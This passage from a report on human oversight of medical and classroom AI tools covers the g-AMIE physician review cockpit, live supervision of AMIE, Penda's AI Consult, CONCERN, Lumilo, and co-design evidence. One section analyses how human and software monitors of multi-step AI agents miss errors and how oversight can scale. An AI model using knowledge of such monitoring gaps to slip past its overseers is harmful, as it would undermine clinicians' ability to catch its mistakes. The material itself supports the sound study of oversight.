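| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Raters judged the final result poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

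The comparison between g-AMIE and the clinicians is unfair because physicians learn to form diagnoses while they interview a patient, and these physicians had no training in withholding them. The results are more informative about the overseers.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study of AMIE. But this compares two separate experiments, and physicians do not usually see patients by text chat. Reviews of g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviews of the clinicians' cases, probably because the AI's notes were much longer.

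The overseers accepted g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases. They accepted just as many messages from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose first diagnosis was correct much less often. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, since a message can recommend the right tests even if its first diagnosis is wrong. Still, the acceptance rate is weak evidence of how well the overseers told good work from bad. The independent raters thought that the overseer had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

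The physicians' edits seldom improved the quality of the diagnoses. Across g-AMIE's 60 cases, they made the diagnoses better in four (6.7%), worse in 13 (21.7%) and no different in 43.

g-AMIE's notes had less to correct than the clinicians' notes because its first diagnosis was already right in 49 cases, which may be why edits helped the clinicians' notes more often. The overseers and the raters may also have disagreed about what makes a good note. Edits tended to improve the recommendations for follow-up, but they made the choice of tests worse.

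Overseers also consistently corrected details that the AI had got wrong. One g-AMIE note left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and included an argument that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A physician who read only the note could have found this argument convincing. She could find the mistake by checking the transcript, which is a good reason to show it, though the researchers did not test the cockpit without the transcript.

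Seven of the overseers later filled in a workload questionnaire and gave interviews. They liked the familiar format but found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at once. They wanted bullet points instead of the long paragraph about the patient's history, and a label showing whether the case came from an emergency department or a family practice. They also wanted more than the two choices offered at the end, including options to phone the patient, order tests or send the patient straight to emergency care.

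The editing function is another case where practitioners' preferences may not match their performance. The physicians who helped design the cockpit considered it crucial, but those who used it found it tiring and rarely improved a diagnosis with it. It should still be kept, because overseers need some way to correct a wrong diagnosis. A design team could try asking them to name the fact or conclusion they dispute before they rewrite anything, which might discourage edits that only change the style.

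Vedadi and colleagues did not have overseers review the same cases with a different interface, so their study cannot show whether the ten physicians' ideas made oversight better. The cases were simulated, so no real patient could be harmed, and the overseers had no special training. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which funded the study.

### Live supervision of 100 patients

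A hospital can also have someone watch the conversation as it happens. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults with urgent, non-emergency complaints chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointments. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss with their own clinician.

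A physician watched every conversation over a video call while the patient shared their screen. She had to stop the chat if the patient asked to end it, or if she saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, serious distress caused by the AI, or a potential for clinical harm. Afterwards she spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

The seven supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, but the true rate of such stops could plausibly be as high as 3%. It might be higher among patients the researchers excluded, such as those who were pregnant or had mental health complaints. The supervisors spoke up three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have affected what they typed.

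This kind of oversight takes at least as much of a physician's time as the conversation itself, because she has to be present throughout. Patients who had only a phone could not take part, because screen sharing required a computer, and about 7% of enrolled patients could not finish because of device problems. Brodeur and colleagues present this kind of oversight as a gold standard for early research.

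The patients' own clinicians were a second safeguard, since they received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. But in 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians returned, they said they had not had a chance to read this material. Research staff had to email the transcript because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system. Some clinicians also found it inefficient to receive the transcript outside their usual preparation time, because they then reviewed the same patient more than once.

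The researchers chose not to show clinicians AMIE's written reasoning, mainly because it was too long to read before an appointment. The reasoning might not have helped anyway, because AMIE's confidence rose as a conversation went on but was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was correct. Sorting cases by the AI's confidence, as some participants in the workshops on AI grading proposed, would therefore have sent overseers to the wrong cases about as often as to the right ones.

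### How clinicians reshaped AI Consult

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice instead of a medical degree. In Penda's tool, AI Consult, the clinician writes the notes and OpenAI's GPT-4o language model checks them for mistakes, which reverses the roles in the Google studies. The clinician still has to judge the AI's text, since each alert includes a suggested action and a reason for it.

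In the first version of the tool described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), clinicians pressed a button to ask for feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs in the background. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician can choose to open, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. Penda's quality team wrote the first specification, but much of it changed during testing and the first month of use.

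| What happened in use | What Penda changed |
|---|---|
| Alerts came when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, after the clinician had explained the next steps | The check runs as soon as the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis |
| Acknowledging one red alert set off a check of the next, unfinished section, which produced more alerts | Acknowledging an alert no longer starts a check |
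| Red alerts demanded a much fuller patient history than clinicians there usually record | A more lenient threshold for the history, while missing vital signs still trigger a red alert |
| Clinicians waited in case an alert was on its way | A green tick confirms that the check has finished |
| Alerts asked for tests that the clinics did not offer | New instructions to the model |
| Responses slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once | Faster software, with an average response in under three seconds |

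Staff discovered the slow responses only by watching clinicians at work in every clinic. Penda's own teams made the decisions, but clinicians' reactions affected the thresholds and timing as well as the look of the screen. Participants in most AI design projects never get to influence thresholds or timing.

Penda tested the second version between January and April 2025 by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Independent physicians then read the notes from 5,666 of the 39,849 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. According to Korom and colleagues, that is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. That would mean the physicians found diagnostic errors in roughly a third of the visits without the tool and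 treatment errors in more than half.

However, the physicians judged each visit by its notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

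Even good alerts did little on their own to change what clinicians did. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one section was still red at its last check. The software ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could compare the two groups. After a month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts. Penda then appointed experienced colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how their rates compared with their peers', and the rate fell substantially.

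This policy can weaken oversight because clinicians who rightly reject a bad alert leave the visit red and drop in the ranking. They could move up by changing a correct treatment to clear the alert. Penda could avoid this by letting clinicians record why they rejected an alert and leaving well-founded rejections out of the rate.

The next study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, looked mainly at patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Among more than 9,300 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from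 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that patients did better with the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

Individual patients may still have benefited. One Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a child's condition she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

The trial's reviewers also gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians with AI Consult, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. A University of Birmingham press statement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, presents this as better decision-making. But the trial found no improvement in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition, so the evidence for better decisions comes mostly from the notes.

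An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. It judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged 716 of these responses unjustified. At most 42 of those could have involved unsafe or inappropriate alerts, so at least 674 involved alerts the panel had not faulted. The main problem here was therefore that clinicians did not fully use good advice, rather than that they relied too much on the alerts. These totals do not show how many of the 42 bad alerts clinicians rejected, which would be the most direct measure of their oversight.

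### Supervising agents that act in many steps

An AI agent carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions, such as looking up a record, ordering a test and sending a letter. Suppose a hospital uses agents to prepare patients' discharges, and each discharge takes 40 steps. A nurse who needs 30 seconds to check a step would spend 20 minutes checking every step for one patient. If an agent finishes a discharge in four minutes, the hospital would need five nurses to keep up with one agent.

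Real systems already produce too much output for this kind of review. AI Consult makes more than 8,000 checks a day, and reading them all at 30 seconds each would take about 67 hours. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chatbot for which a physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes. They point out that clinician availability limits how far such a service can grow.

Step-by-step review can also miss errors that involve several steps. An agent might look up a patient's weight, calculate the correct dose for that weight and order the medicine. Each step looks right, but the weight is two years old and the patient has since lost 20 kilograms. The nurse approving the order would need to see where the weight came from. If only one step in 200 is wrong, she will also find it hard to keep looking closely, because she will be approving almost everything.

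Software can do some of the checking, as in g-AMIE, but it makes mistakes. In a test on earlier conversations, the model behind g-AMIE's second program agreed with human labels on 96% of replies. The conversations averaged 13 turns, so if its mistakes were spread at random, about four in ten conversations would contain at least one. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, such as an unnecessary rewrite, but someone still has to watch for the others.

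What practitioners asked for in these projects suggests some alternatives to reviewing every step, although they were not supervising large numbers of agents. Penda's clinicians needed interruptions only for serious problems, while they could still change course. The physicians who used the cockpit wanted a short summary with the evidence beside it, and more ways to respond than yes or no. They also said they would always check certain warning signs themselves.

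With the discharge agent, for example, the nurse could approve a plan at the start, much as Swedish dispatchers do with their traffic plan. The agent would then work alone until it reached an action that is hard to undo, such as sending a prescription to a pharmacy. Before sending it, the agent would show her the prescription and the facts behind the dose, including the patient's weight and when it was recorded. g-AMIE already works somewhat like this, since it interviews the patient without a physician but a physician must approve its advice before the patient receives it.

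The AI can also refer only the questions it cannot answer to people. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, sends these questions to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. The nurse-midwives have much less to read this way, but the method works only if the software can detect which questions it cannot answer, and AMIE's confidence did not indicate this.

None of the studies of g-AMIE, AMIE and AI Consult measured how well one person can supervise several agents, so these arrangements still need testing. To compare displays, a hospital could use old records with a few planted errors, such as the outdated weight, much as it would for a risk score. It would also need to find out how many agents each nurse could supervise before she started missing errors.

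## Do patients or students fare better in randomised trials?

Two tools that practitioners helped to design appear to have improved outcomes in randomised trials. They are CONCERN, an early warning score for hospital patients, and Lumilo, the smart glasses that show teachers which pupils need help. In both trials, researchers randomly assigned whole groups, such as wards or classes, to have the tool or go without it (cluster randomisation). This suits a tool that a whole team shares, but because patients on one ward share staff and routines, the trial needs more patients than one that assigns each patient separately.

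### A score built on nurses' charting

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) is an early warning score based largely on how nurses record a patient's measurements, whereas most such scores are based on the measured values. Its designers started from the observation that nurses watch a patient more closely when they are worried, often before the vital signs change.

*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives two examples of nursing decisions that its software treats as signs of concern. In one, a nurse takes vital signs every two hours, rather than every six as ward policy requires, because the patient has changed slightly. In the other, a nurse withholds a scheduled heart medicine because the patient's heart rate is about 60, when it is usually about 90. The software also looks for readings at unusual times, comments beside readings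 and worrying phrases in nursing notes. If a nurse checks a patient again after twenty minutes and records what she finds, the extra entry may itself raise the software's score.

The software recalculates the risk every hour and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list that nurses, physicians and other prescribers see when they log in. The icon does not interrupt their work. Double-clicking opens a screen with the factors behind the score, its trend over up to 72 hours and a comparison with other patients in the hospital.

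*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) compared CONCERN with two standard scores based on vital signs. In past records, a red CONCERN score was about as informative about events 48 hours later as a high standard score was about events six hours later. Reports often cite this 42-hour difference as how much earlier CONCERN detects deterioration, but it does not measure how much sooner the typical patient's alert comes.

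### Supplying data and shaping the display

One way nurses contributed to CONCERN was by supplying data, which is not co-design. Every nurse who charts on a ward with the software supplies data for its score, and in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says that it would not work without them.

A much smaller group helped design the display. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), describes three stages. In design sessions, clinicians discussed a preliminary version and the features they found useful in other tools. In focus groups, they commented on mock-ups and early results. Finally, they tried a working prototype in simulations. The researchers revised the design after each stage.

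In an earlier simulation study by Rossetti and colleagues, 17 nurses and six physicians used prototypes with six invented patients. They thought the score would help them decide whom to see first, and some recognised their own habits in it. They also objected that the score ignored the readings themselves, that nurses often enter readings late and in batches, and that staff might spend more time with the computer and less with patients.

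Clinicians had some influence beyond the look of the screen. According to the protocol, the researchers chose logistic regression, a fairly simple model, partly because a focus group wanted to understand the score. It was also the easiest kind to run on one hospital group's computers. The trial report, however, describes a model that combines many decision trees, which is harder to follow. The detailed screen still lists the factors behind each score, so the researchers may have met the clinicians' request that way.

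Clinicians' feedback also affected how the software turned scores into colours. The share of patients given each colour has more effect on workload, and according to the protocol it was based on an analysis of past data and a wish to limit alert fatigue. The targets were 2–3% red and 20–25% yellow, which on a 30-bed ward would average less than one red patient and six to eight yellow ones at a time.

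The researchers seem to have made the final decisions, so the process looks more like consultation than joint design, although the protocol calls it participatory. But ten of the trial report's 21 authors are registered nurses, including the two who conceived the study. So nurses had real power over CONCERN, though probably more as researchers than as staff on the wards that used it.

In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, an outside nurse researcher, raises a weakness that ward staff might have warned the researchers about. Charting habits differ between wards and even between nurses on one ward, and staff enter readings later on busy shifts, when patients may also be sicker. Participants in the simulation had in fact mentioned this delay. Gleason adds that nurses may start to chart more to show that they are worried. This could be useful,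 but it would change the data the model depends on.

The researchers had expected charting to change and planned to release a new version of the model every three months. After seeing the first hospital group's results, they concluded that the model did not need an update and used the same version throughout the trial.

### Deaths on 74 hospital units

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Staff could see the system's warning score on 37 of the units but not on the other 37. The units included ordinary wards and intensive care. Each of the two hospital groups took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. The hospitals' rules on when to call for help stayed the same on all units.

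The analysis covered 60,893 adult hospital stays and excluded patients who were in palliative care or already had a do-not-resuscitate order. The recorded death rate was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, which NEJM Journal Watch translates into one death avoided for every 250 patients.

The adjusted hazard ratio for death was 0.64, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.78. This means that among patients still alive at any point in their stay, those whose teams saw the score were dying at about 64% of the rate of the others.

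The usual-care group had more intensive care units (12 versus nine) and its patients had slightly more long-term illness, which would explain some extra deaths. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for both differences, and the hazard ratio hardly changed. Patients and staff also moved between units with and without the score, which would normally make a real effect look smaller.

But these figures leave out some deaths in hospital, because Rossetti and colleagues say they counted patients who died "as the first negative event". If a patient first developed sepsis, had a cardiac arrest or moved unexpectedly to intensive care, the analysis recorded that event and not a later death. One footnote describes the analysis of deaths more broadly, but the numbers fit the narrow definition.

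| First event during the stay | With CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted hazard ratio (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Discharge alive | 30,754 | 25,521 | 1.11 (1.09–1.13) |
| All stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | – |

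The first five rows add up exactly to the total in each group, so a patient who had sepsis and later died must appear in only one of them.

This matters because transfers to intensive care rose. If a patient who would have died on the ward is moved to intensive care and dies there, the number of recorded deaths falls by one even though the patient still died. The hazard ratios imply that the CONCERN group had roughly 100 fewer recorded deaths and 100 more transfers than it otherwise would have. The extra transfers could explain the whole reduction only if nearly all of those patients died in intensive care, which is unlikely. But some of them probably did, and the main results do not give the total number of deaths, so the reduction in all hospital deaths may be a good deal smaller than 36%.

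A count of all deaths in each group, whatever happened before them, would largely settle the question. The hospitals' records should contain this information.

### Transfers and length of stay

The rise in unplanned transfers, about three more per 1,000 stays, is hard to interpret even apart from its effect on the death count. Rossetti and colleagues regard it as a sign that staff acted sooner, and cite earlier research in which prompt transfer improved survival. A transfer can also mean that a patient got worse on the ward, or that a yellow icon worried a physician about someone who would have recovered there. Gleason raises the last possibility herself when she asks whether an early rescue was needed at all.

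For this reason, *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials, does not rank ward monitoring systems by their effect on transfers. In the six trials with usable data, none of the three kinds of monitoring clearly raised or lowered transfers compared with usual care. Physicians could find out which explanation fits CONCERN by reviewing a sample of the transferred patients' records, without knowing which units had the score, and judging whether each patient needed intensive care when transferred.

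Average stays in the trial were 157.9 hours with CONCERN and 172.7 hours without it, a difference of about 15 hours, or 8.6%. The adjusted rate ratio of 0.914 in the abstract gives the same percentage. The abstract also states that stays were 11.2% shorter, but 8.6% is the better figure to use.

Even this difference may be partly due to how the researchers grouped patients. For length of stay, they assigned each patient to the group in which she had spent most of her time. A patient who spent two days on a ward with CONCERN and a week on a unit without it counted as usual care. This analysis also did not adjust for time in intensive care, where patients tend to stay longer, and the usual-care group had spent more time there. A separate analysis that did adjust for it also found earlier discharge with CONCERN, so the direction of the effect is probably right.

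CONCERN's result stands out because the evidence for early warning scores in general is weak. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of reviews, found mixed evidence on whether the scores reduce deaths. One pooled analysis found fewer unexpected deaths after hospitals introduced scores, but its data came mostly from studies that were not randomised.

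The trial also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, in two urban health systems in one region. A score that depends on charting habits may work differently in a hospital where nurses chart less, or where monitors send their readings straight to the record. Such a hospital would at least need to run the software without showing staff the scores before relying on it, and preferably repeat the trial.

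### Lumilo in 18 classes

The Lumilo experiment measured both what teachers did and what pupils learned. Holstein and Aleven recruited eight experienced maths teachers at four schools, with 18 classes and 343 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three conditions:

- The teacher wore the full glasses, with symbols above pupils' heads and details of their errors.
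- The teacher wore glasses that showed no analysis, but could still select a pupil and see that pupil's screen from across the room.
- The teacher wore no glasses and walked around the class as usual.

Pupils practised linear equations with AI tutoring software for two lessons, with a 15-minute test before and after. The researchers excluded 57 pupils (17%) who missed at least one day and analysed the other 286. Pupils are unlikely to have stayed away because of their teacher's glasses, so the exclusions probably did not favour any condition. But the results apply only to pupils who attended every lesson, and frequent absentees may be the ones who most need help.

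Pupils learned more when their teacher wore the full glasses than in either of the other conditions. Holstein and Aleven show the gains in a graph but give no figures in the text, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. This was a demanding comparison, because even the pupils whose teachers had no glasses were using tutoring software, which earlier research had found effective.

Pupils may work harder when a teacher in a futuristic headset seems to be watching them, and a teacher may pay more attention when she can look at any screen from a distance. Both would also happen with the reduced glasses used in the middle condition, so the extra learning with the full version most likely came from its analysis of pupils' work. Holstein and Aleven conclude that part of Lumilo's benefit came from this analysis and part from wearing the glasses at all.

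The teachers knew which version they were wearing, so their expectations could have affected the results. The researchers assigned classes separately for each teacher so that a good teacher would not end up in only one condition. But there were only 18 classes, and the eight teachers would have needed at least 24 for each of them to try all three conditions, so some of the comparison is between different teachers.

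The records of where teachers stood support the researchers' explanation. With the full glasses, teachers spent much more of their time with pupils who had scored low on the first test. Those pupils gained more than similar pupils in the other two conditions, while pupils with high scores did equally well in all three. In the other two conditions, pupils who started ahead tended to gain more from the software, so the gap widened, whereas the full glasses reduced it.

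The researchers had set out this sequence in their Causal Alignment Analysis. Because they measured both where teachers went and what pupils learned, they have better grounds for attributing the learning to the display than test scores alone would give. In the earlier pilots, visits to a pupil lasted about 24 seconds on average, which suggests that short visits can be useful if they reach the right pupils.

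The second test came right after two lessons on one topic, so it cannot show whether the pupils still knew more a month later or whether teachers would keep using the glasses for a whole school year. The glasses may help less once the novelty wears off, or more once the teacher learns to read the display quickly.

### Trials without a clear benefit

Practitioner involvement has not always led to better results in randomised trials. Dispatchers had commented on the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest alert, and clinicians had reshaped Penda's AI Consult, but neither the Copenhagen trial nor the later Penda trial found a clear benefit in its main measures.

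These results may differ because some of the tools gave their users more new information than others. CONCERN shows physicians that a nurse is worried, which they may not know if they are on another ward. The Lumilo glasses show a teacher what is happening on 20 screens that she cannot watch at once. Copenhagen's dispatchers, however, were already listening to the call that the software was analysing. The tools, users and outcomes also differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

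A trial can also miss a real benefit because it is too small. Suppose treatment fails for 2.0% of patients, and a tool reduces this to 1.7%. A trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if it assigned patients individually. Penda's trial had about 9,300 patients in total. It could have detected a halving of the failure rate, but a tool that only advises clinicians is unlikely to reduce it that much.

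Process measures need far fewer observations. About 150 independent decisions in each group would be enough to detect a rise in appropriate decisions from 84% to 94%, the difference between MDCalc and PE Dx in the simulation. This is one reason why researchers report what practitioners did much more often than what happened to patients.

A hospital that cannot run a trial of 60,000 stays can still learn from a smaller one if it measures a process with a known link to outcomes. For example, time to antibiotics for patients with sepsis would be a better measure than the number of alerts staff open. For an oversight interface, the share of wrong outputs that staff catch would be better still, but neither CONCERN's trial nor Lumilo's measured it.

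The table below compares these trials with the evidence on AWARE and PE Dx.

| Tool | Practitioners' role | Comparison | Process result | Outcome result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Nurses and physicians commented on designs and tried prototypes; nurses' charting supplies the data | 37 hospital units with the score, 37 without | More unplanned transfers to intensive care (hazard ratio 1.25) | Fewer deaths as the first event (0.55% against 0.95%); stays 8.6% shorter |
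| Lumilo | Teachers took part from first interviews to pilots and helped adjust the alerts | 18 classes: full glasses, glasses without analysis, or none | More of the teacher's time for pupils with low first scores | More learning than in either other condition |
| AI Consult | Clinicians' reactions changed the timing and thresholds | 103 clinical officers with or without the tool | Higher ratings for notes; no improvement in antibiotic prescribing | No clear difference in treatment failure (2.2% against 2.0%) |
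| Copenhagen alert | Dispatchers commented in workshops | Alert shown or hidden at random | No clear difference in arrests recognised (93.1% against 90.5%) | Not among the main results |
| AWARE | Clinicians described the information they needed | Groups switched to the tool in random order | Less time gathering data before rounds | Only a comparison with earlier patients |
| PE Dx | Clinicians gave interviews; two joined the design sessions | The same physicians with MDCalc, then PE Dx, in a simulation | More appropriate decisions (94% against 84%) | None, because the patients were invented |

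## Was it the co-design that made the difference?

Practitioners helped to design both CONCERN and Lumilo, and both tools did well in their trials. But neither trial compared the tool with one that experts had designed alone, so the results don't show how much co-design contributed.

Suppose a hospital co-designs an early warning display, and the wards that have it treat 65% of deteriorating patients in time, compared with 50% on the other wards. This comparison can't show how much of the 15-point difference came from co-design. The risk model might account for nine points, staff training for three, the researchers' attention for two and co-design for one. Or co-design might account for most of the difference, because staff would have ignored the same model if its display had been worse.

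Some trials do separate parts of the package. In Copenhagen, the same trained dispatchers took calls with and without the alert, so training could not have caused a difference. Lumilo's trial included a comparison with glasses that lacked the analysis, which separated the effect of the headset from that of the analysis. But these comparisons isolate the effect of what the tool displayed, so they provide little evidence about the effect of how the team arrived at the design.

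The PE Dx simulation came closer, because physicians used both PE Dx and a website for the same risk scores. But PE Dx also filled in data automatically and showed the guideline's recommendation, and experts working alone could have thought of both features.

### User involvement in software projects

Researchers have studied the same question in business and other software for decades. In *A systematic review on the relationship between user involvement and system success* (2015), Bano and Zowghi note that studies have not always found that involving users makes a system succeed, though people have long assumed it does. An earlier version of their review, *User involvement in software development and system success*, covered 87 studies from 1980 to 2012. Of these, 59 reported that involvement contributed to success and seven that it did harm, while the other 21 had uncertain results.

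Favourable studies outnumber unfavourable ones by eight to one, but a count does not show how large the benefit was, and it gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one. Many studies in this field also only correlate user involvement with success. A company with good managers and a realistic budget is more likely both to consult its users and to finish a working system, so the two would be correlated even if consultation achieved nothing.

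Other reviews of this literature reach different conclusions. *A New Look at the Relationship between User Involvement in Systems Development* covers 28 studies and concludes that involvement is important, although earlier results were mixed. *A Critical Review of the Role of User Participation in IS Success* covers 46 studies and describes the exact relationship between participation and success as unclear.

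Jun He and William King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined 82 studies and found that user participation had a minimal to moderate benefit overall. The effect was stronger on users' attitudes and behaviour, such as satisfaction, than on productivity.

As the experiments on preference showed, satisfied nurses will not necessarily catch more wrong scores. The better attitudes may also be limited to people who took part. If six of a ward's 60 nurses attend the workshops, the other 54 get a screen they did not help design.

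### Features of decision support

Medical researchers have more direct evidence, from randomised trials of software that advises clinicians. In *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) pooled 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients. On average, the software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, which in a typical trial would mean an increase from about 39% to 45%. In the 30 trials that reported clinical results, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, the median gain was only 0.3 percentage points.

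The trials' results varied far more than chance would explain. In the most successful quarter of trials, the gain in recommended care was between 10 and 62 points. Co-design is an obvious possible explanation for why these systems worked better than the rest.

Kwan and colleagues tested whether consulting users made a difference, but only seven of the 122 trials reported that developers had done so. The average gain in these seven was 0.1 points larger than in the others, with a plausible range from 7.3 points smaller to 7.5 points larger. Consultation could therefore have more than doubled the usual gain of 5.8 points or cancelled it. This result is too imprecise to count against co-design.

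*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) analysed 162 trials, 94 of which found an improvement in care or patients' health. Developers had consulted local users in 19% of the successful trials and 18% of the unsuccessful ones. But "consulted" meant that users had helped write the software's recommendations, so a team that designed every screen with nurses but took its recommendations from a national guideline would not have counted.

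The table compares this result with those for other features. An odds ratio of 1 means that systems with and without the feature succeeded equally often.

| Feature | Odds ratio for success (Roshanov and colleagues) | Extra gain in percentage points (Kwan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers consulted users | 1.11 (0.49 to 2.48) | 0.1 (−7.3 to 7.5) |
| Clinicians had to give a reason for rejecting advice | 11.23 (1.98 to 63.72) | 4.8 (0.1 to 9.6) |
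| Developers tested their own system | 4.35 (1.66 to 11.44) | −1.5 (−5.1 to 2.0) |
| Users received training or education | 1.52 (0.76 to 3.02) | −0.8 (−4.4 to 2.8) |

The two reviews define some features slightly differently, and only the odds ratios of 11.23 and 4.35 take other features into account.

Both reviews associate better results with making practitioners justify every rejection of the system's advice, a tiresome requirement that they might well vote against. It can also be dangerous. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert about prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a certain antibiotic. To override it, prescribers had to confirm a particular diagnosis or contact the pharmacist. They dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% when a pharmacist phoned them with the same advice. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had wrongly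 delayed treatment for four patients.

This alert worked very well by the usual measure of decision support, which is whether clinicians do what the software recommends. But an overseer also has to reject bad recommendations, and neither review measured that. Even a much more precise estimate of how consultation affects compliance would not show whether co-design helps people catch an AI's errors.

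All these comparisons are also between different systems in different hospitals, so differences other than co-design could affect the results. For example, clinicians often ask for a tool inside the record system they already use. Roshanov and colleagues found that systems built into electronic records succeeded less often than others (odds ratio 0.37), possibly because their alerts competed with many more. If co-design teams tend to grant this request, their tools might do worse on average for a reason unrelated to the rest of the design.

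Co-design might also work mainly by getting people to use the tool. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) looked for features associated with higher use. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, they found that clinicians used the systems about 34% of the time. Use was higher where developers had formally checked that the necessary patient data were available and reliable, and where they had addressed other barriers to the intended change.

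Practitioners know a lot about both. A nurse can tell a team that breathing rates reach the record 25 minutes late, or that no physician will come because of a score alone. This suggests that the interviews and observation at the start of a project may contribute more than the sketching sessions, though these figures are correlations too.

### What gets published

Only 12.4% of the studies that otherwise qualified for Kouri and colleagues' review reported how much clinicians used the software. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a tool failed because its advice was poor or because clinicians didn't use it.

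Descriptions of co-design are often just as thin. A paper might state only that its authors developed a tool "with input from clinicians", which could mean anything from one email to nine design sessions. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 sets of guidance for people who build, test or report on such tools. Nine made no recommendations about practitioners, and five of those were guidelines for reporting research. None of the reporting guidelines required expert clinical input.

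Some teams probably consult users without reporting it, which would hide part of any real benefit. Suppose consultation adds four points to a system's effect, and half of the 115 trials in Kwan and colleagues' comparison group included unreported consultation. That group's average would rise by two points, and the comparison would show only half of the true difference.

In *Clinician involvement in research on machine learning–based predictive clinical decision support*, Schwartz, Moy and colleagues (2021) aimed to describe how often and in what ways clinicians take part in building and testing predictive tools for hospitals. Better records of clinicians' involvement would help sort trials correctly, but they cannot show whether that involvement improved the tools.

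Publication bias, by contrast, makes co-design look better than it is. Suppose 100 teams each test a co-designed screen that makes no difference. By chance, two or three will find a statistically significant benefit. If those two or three all publish and only a tenth of the others do, about one in five published studies will report a benefit that does not exist.

Trials of decision support show signs of such a bias. In Kwan and colleagues' review, the smaller trials found gains 3.7 points larger than the bigger ones did. This could be because small trials with disappointing results tend to stay unpublished, although researchers may also give each clinician more help in a small trial.

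Tests by a system's own developers raise a similar worry. With an odds ratio of 4.35, if outside researchers found a benefit in 40% of their trials, developers would find one in about 74% of theirs. Roshanov and colleagues suggest that developers may be less willing to publish failures, but also that they know best how to make their system work. The evidence conflicts, because Kwan and colleagues measured the size of the gain and found no advantage for developers. Still, the teams behind CONCERN, Lumilo and PE Dx all tested their own tools, and a trial by outsiders would be more convincing.

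### Two interfaces for the same AI

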